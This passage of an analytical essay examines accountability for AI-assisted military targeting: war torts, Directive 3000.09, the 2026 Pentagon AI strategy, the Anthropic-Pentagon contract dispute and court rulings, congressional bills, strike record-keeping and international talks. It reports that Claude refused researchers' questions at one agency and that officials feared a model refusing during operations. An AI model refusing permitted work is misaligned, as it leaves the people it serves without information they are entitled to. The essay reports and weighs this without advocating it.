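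### Compensation without proof of a crime

In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued that states should be liable for serious violations of the laws of war caused by autonomous weapons, even if no human acted wilfully. A tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim compensation without a criminal conviction. In a 2022 article, she extended the idea to every kind of weapon and to all civilian harm in war, including harm from lawful attacks.

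The later version suits decision support better. The families in Minab would have to show that an American missile killed their children, but not who ignored which warning or whether Maven or an analyst made the mistake. The Pentagon could keep its software secret without defeating the claim. Families of people killed despite every precaution would also be paid.

There are good objections to this kind of compensation. Rich states might come to treat dead civilians as an expense. Claims would be hard to verify in a war zone, and an enemy government could inflate them. The Iranian counts for Minab, for example, don't agree with one another. Compensation also doesn't replace punishment for someone who was reckless, though Crootof means it to exist alongside criminal law. The biggest obstacle is that states would have to agree to it, including those that would pay the most because they bomb the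 most.

The sums wouldn't be large by military standards. At the Vincennes rates, assuming all the adults earned a wage, compensation for the 157 people Airwars identified would come to about $29 million. If the nine staff cut from Central Command's civilian-harm team cost $200,000 a year each, the same money would have employed them for about 16 years. Commanders who had to pay such claims from their headquarters' budget would have a reason to keep the team. If the Treasury paid instead, the families would receive the same amount, but the commanders who decide how much checking to do would hardly notice the expense.

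## Directives, records and contracts that govern use

Courts and compensation schemes deal with a strike after people have died. Directives, record-keeping rules and contracts can limit how staff use the software before a strike, but most existing ones concern weapons rather than the software, or leave their main terms undefined.

### Pentagon Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and last updated it in 2023, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Lyngaas reported in May 2026 that the 2023 version was still in effect.

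The directive's central rule requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". According to an American government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, people don't have to control the weapon by hand, but they do have to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use it. A commander who sends a drone to hunt launchers over empty desert for an hour might meet this standard without seeing each target, while the same drone over a town would need much closer supervision. Some flexibility makes sense because no single level of supervision suits both an air-defence gun and a bomber, but it also makes a breach very hard to prove.

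The rule is mainly about design. A weapon can comply if it is built so that its operator can stop it, even if in practice the operator never has time to. The directive separately requires people to use these weapons with "appropriate care", which is just as open to interpretation.

Software that only recommends probably falls outside the directive because it isn't a weapon. The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets a person has selected. Spotting and prioritising targets can count as functions of such a weapon, so the directive applies if a missile's own seeker highlights possible launchers for its operator. But if Maven highlights the same launchers with the same vision model, and an officer then sends an aircraft with an ordinary guided bomb, the directive applies at most to the bomb. A lawyer could argue that Maven becomes part of a weapon system when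 it sends a fire mission to the artillery, but few people seem to read the directive that way. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that extending the directive to planning software would be a "big change".

Some rules do cover advisory software. The laws of war apply to any strike, though Lyngaas points out that they set no explicit limits on where in the kill chain armed forces may use AI. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles cover all its AI, and one requires that AI be traceable, meaning that staff understand the technology and can audit its data sources and design. Traceability would help an investigator find out how engineers trained Maven's vision models, but the principle doesn't clearly oblige anyone to save what Maven displayed at the time of a strike.

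### The January 2026 strategy

The AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026 is mainly about speed. It calls for AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", an effort that became Agent Network. Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and writes that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning models that don't fully do what people intend.

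The strategy doesn't contradict the directive, because an agent that drafts a plan isn't a weapon. But 30 days is a short time to find out how a model fails. Suppose a headquarters runs two test exercises a day, and the new model makes a dangerous mistake in 2 per cent of them. After 60 exercises, there is still about a 30 per cent chance that nobody has seen the mistake. The next model may have arrived by then, and the testers would have to start again.

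Hegseth also ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into the Pentagon's AI contracts within 180 days. Under that wording, a supplier can't forbid any use that the law allows.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In talks the following winter, the company asked for assurances that nobody would use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons and that the law hadn't caught up with the surveillance AI made possible. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use the models for all lawful purposes, and the talks collapsed.

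Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon bar a company's products from its own systems and from its contractors' work for the department. The Pentagon normally reserves the label for firms linked to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays CNBC's coverage.

The Pentagon's strongest argument is about reliability. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary of the case, reports that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic objected that a possible operation would break its terms. Officials feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations. That fear is reasonable, because if a model stops summarising reports while aircraft are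 on their way to the barn, the staff lose information when they need it. But the Pentagon could have dealt with that risk by keeping a second model ready or by ending the contract, and neither would have affected what other companies buy.

It also kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. This casts some doubt on the claim that Claude was a serious danger, although replacing a model on classified networks takes months.

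The two sides describe the restrictions differently. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. His list is much longer than the two exceptions most accounts give. Perhaps he was describing the company's standard terms rather than the ones it offered in the talks.

Anthropic went to court twice because the Pentagon had relied on two laws to designate it a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation invalid. She also found that it was unconstitutional retaliation against the company for speaking publicly about its concerns, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

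A majority of the judges in Washington held that, under a 2018 law on federal purchasing, a company can be a supply chain risk without meaning any harm. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law required malicious intent. The majority gave weight to the fact that Anthropic trains Claude and could in theory send updates, although the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version after installation.

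That reasoning could apply to nearly every AI supplier, since they all train their own models and release updates. It lends some support to Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials also asked the court to reconsider. They pointed out that Hegseth had announced the designation four days before he made the formal determination, and argued that officials had supplied the reasons afterwards.

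Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to take the case because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive, but three cases are not much to base a forecast on.

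Whether a company should be able to set such limits is disputable. Companies, unlike elected governments, don't answer to voters for how wars are fought, and a general can't stop to ask a supplier's permission during a battle. But the supplier may know better than the customer where its model fails, and a contract that allows "any lawful use" restricts the Pentagon only as far as the law does, which isn't very far for advisory software.

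Sources told Lyngaas that tools such as Claude flagged potential targets for commanders in Iran, and neither of Anthropic's two exceptions would have prevented this. A contract also binds only the companies that sign it, and the Pentagon replaced Anthropic with suppliers that accepted the Pentagon's terms.

### What Congress may add

A law would apply whichever company supplied the model. Both chambers have put AI clauses into their versions of the 2027 defence bill, which Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares in detail:

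| | House version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Weapons, plus AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions on force | Autonomous weapons, plus AI used in targeting |
| Who writes the details | The Pentagon, by revising Directive 3000.09 | Partly Congress, which defines "ultimate human responsibility" |
| Human role | New rules on human responsibility and intervention | Commanders must be able to supervise the system, step in and stop it |
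| Records | Reports of incidents, plus new rules on auditing and tracing | A central collection of failures |

The House version would cover almost every kind of software used between detecting a launcher and striking it. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes a list that includes operational planning, target development, choosing weapons and recommending an attack. The phrase "materially influence" is very broad. A program that translates intercepted calls materially influences a strike if a caller reveals where the launcher is. The Pentagon would therefore have to sort systems into categories with different duties, as the bill requires. It could also comply by adding advisory software to the directive and repeating the directive's term "appropriate".

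The Senate's definition is more exact, but it fits weapons better than software that gives advice. It would require a commander to be able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system". Maven doesn't use force, so a commander who can call back the aircraft may satisfy the definition without having seen any of the evidence. The Senate bill would also require commanders to understand the operational context, and it would have staff trained to question and override the software. These clauses would help the captain deciding about the barn more than the definition would.

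The Senate bill would ban three uses: AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons, certain kinds of domestic surveillance, and lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgement. The last two are close to the exceptions that the Pentagon refused to accept in a contract with Anthropic, so Congress may impose roughly the same limits by law.

Neither version specifies how much time or information an approver needs, or limits how many targets a headquarters may approve in a day. Just Security also finds that the separate Senate bills behind these clauses don't systematically require anyone to assess a system's possible effects on civilians before the armed forces start using it. Bill Bender, a retired general who was the Air Force's chief information officer, supports oversight but warns that Congress would have to loosen restrictions promptly as the software improves. His concern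 is fair for a limit written into law for one generation of software, but it applies less to a duty to keep records, because records would remain useful however good the software became.

Negotiators from both chambers were still working on a final text, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. They could drop any of the AI clauses. But Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) names Senator Jack Reed as next in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee. The main AI section of the Senate version draws on a bill that Reed wrote with Senator Chris Coons, so he is likely to try again if negotiators drop it.

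### Reconstructing a recommendation

To enforce any of these rules, investigators have to find out what the software did, and the Pentagon may not always be able to tell them. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, writes that when the Pentagon was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used.

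This is a second-hand report from a campaigner for binding rules. The statement could mean that no records exist, or that they exist but are hard to search. Hehir is probably referring to the night of 2 February 2024, when American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Later that month Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped to identify targets for those strikes. So officials could say that AI had contributed to the operation, but apparently not whether it had contributed to a particular strike.

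Without records of which targets software proposed, nobody can work out whether it makes targeting better or worse. Suppose a force carries out 1,000 strikes and 30 hit the wrong building, an error rate of 3 per cent. If software proposed 400 of the targets, including 20 of the wrong ones, its error rate is 5 per cent, against 1.7 per cent for the other 600. A commander who knows only the overall rate has no reason to suspect a problem with the software.

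For a single strike, investigators would need at least six things:

| What to save | Why investigators need it |
|---|---|
| The data as they stood at the time | Somebody may correct the database the next morning |
| The version and settings of each model | An update may change the answer |
| The output on each person's screen | The screen may have left out a low score |
| When each person opened and closed the file | This sets an upper limit on how long they studied it |
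| Every change, with the name of whoever made it | An analyst may have changed "lorry" to "launcher" |
| Who approved the strike, and under what authority | Otherwise each officer can say that the decision was another's |

Say an aircraft bombs the barn and kills a farmer's family. The next day, an analyst corrects the entry to "occupied farm". A month later, an investigator sees the corrected entry in the file and concludes that the captain ignored it. If the old entry had been saved, the investigator would clear the captain and look instead at whoever was supposed to keep the entry current.

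The system has to store the text that the captain read, because running the software again may not reproduce it. Language models can answer the same question differently on two occasions, and the model that advised the captain may no longer be on the network. If an AI agent chose the evidence, the log also needs to include the reports that the agent found and discarded, or it will show only what the captain saw.

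Cost is a weak objection to keeping records of each strike. At 100 megabytes each for text and still images, records of the 13,000 strikes that officials credit to Maven in the war with Iran would take up 1.3 terabytes and fit on one ordinary hard drive. Video would need far more space, and so would records of rejected nominations, which investigators need to tell whether officers ever reject any. The system can save all this automatically, so recordkeeping needn't delay a strike.

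A better objection is security, because an enemy who stole the logs would learn which vehicles the software misses and what evidence persuades officers. But armed forces already keep a target database that is just as sensitive. Officers may also dislike a record that could end their careers, though it could protect a junior officer whose superiors had withheld a warning.

In Congress, a bill from Senator Mark Kelly would make the Pentagon keep records of targeting decisions, and one from Senator Adam Schiff would require a named, accountable commander for each engagement "or class of engagements". But Just Security notes that the bills give little guidance on which information to keep. Schiff's wording might also let one general answer for a thousand strikes as a single class, and investigators would then learn very little about any one strike.

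It is also unclear who answers for Maven itself. In November 2026 the Pentagon gave the office in charge of the platform a new name, the Super Intelligence Office, and removed most of its leaders' names from its website. Spokespeople then declined to confirm who directs the Maven programme, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. People inside the department presumably know, but Congress and outside investigators can't easily question an official whose name they don't have.

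### Inspectors and hearings

The Pentagon's inspector general, who can read classified logs, reviewed the department's civilian-harm mitigation programme in May 2026. The review is a useful check on whether the programme follows its own policy, but anyone asking whether staff properly checked a particular building would still need the records of that strike.

Just Security writes that the policies on civilian harm remain intact on paper, but the resources behind them have shrunk drastically since early 2025. The administration has also tried to close the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which develops training and doctrine on civilian harm. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, the administration can't close the center unless Congress changes the law that requires it.

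On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), expressly includes decision support systems, which many official discussions leave out.

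The hearing is likely to have little influence. The commission cannot amend or pass bills. The hearing's five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, a university and two policy institutes. They could explain why rushed approvals are dangerous, but nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir was there to say how long officers spend on each approval.

### International talks

The most advanced international talks concern autonomous weapons. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a new rule.

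The members held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Russia rejected the word "negotiate". Early on 21 November, the members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years, as Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. A group of government experts will draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

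Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC's disappointment seems more justified. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), the experts had already agreed on elements of a possible text before the conference. They hadn't settled whether the text would be binding, and that question is still open.

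Supporters could negotiate in another forum where no single country has a veto, as states did when they agreed on a landmine ban in 1997. In October, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution calling for negotiations. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine ban, and they would probably stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons too.

Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons wouldn't limit Maven, as long as an officer still approved each strike.

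Other forums cover advisory software, but without binding rules. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI in general, proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea, and asked the secretary-general to collect states' views. The same two countries started the REAIM summits (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), which have taken place in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña in Spain. At A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed voluntary commitments on human responsibility, testing and training, but the United States and China did not.

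A 2023 American declaration, endorsed by dozens of other countries, also covers decision support. It says that each country's own defence staff should be able to audit the documentation of its military AI. Keeping this modest promise would make it easier for a country to investigate a mistaken strike.

The ICRC wants decision support systems to assist human judgement, not replace it, but the bans it proposes are on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. An equivalent ban on advisory software would be hard to write, because the same program can help an officer notice a family beside a target or rush the officer into bombing it.

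A treaty on decision support would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count launchers, but they can't see from outside whether an officer spent 20 seconds or 20 minutes reviewing a file, and no army would show a rival its targeting logs. States might more easily agree on which records each must keep, since an army can follow such a rule and use the records in its own investigations without revealing its targets.
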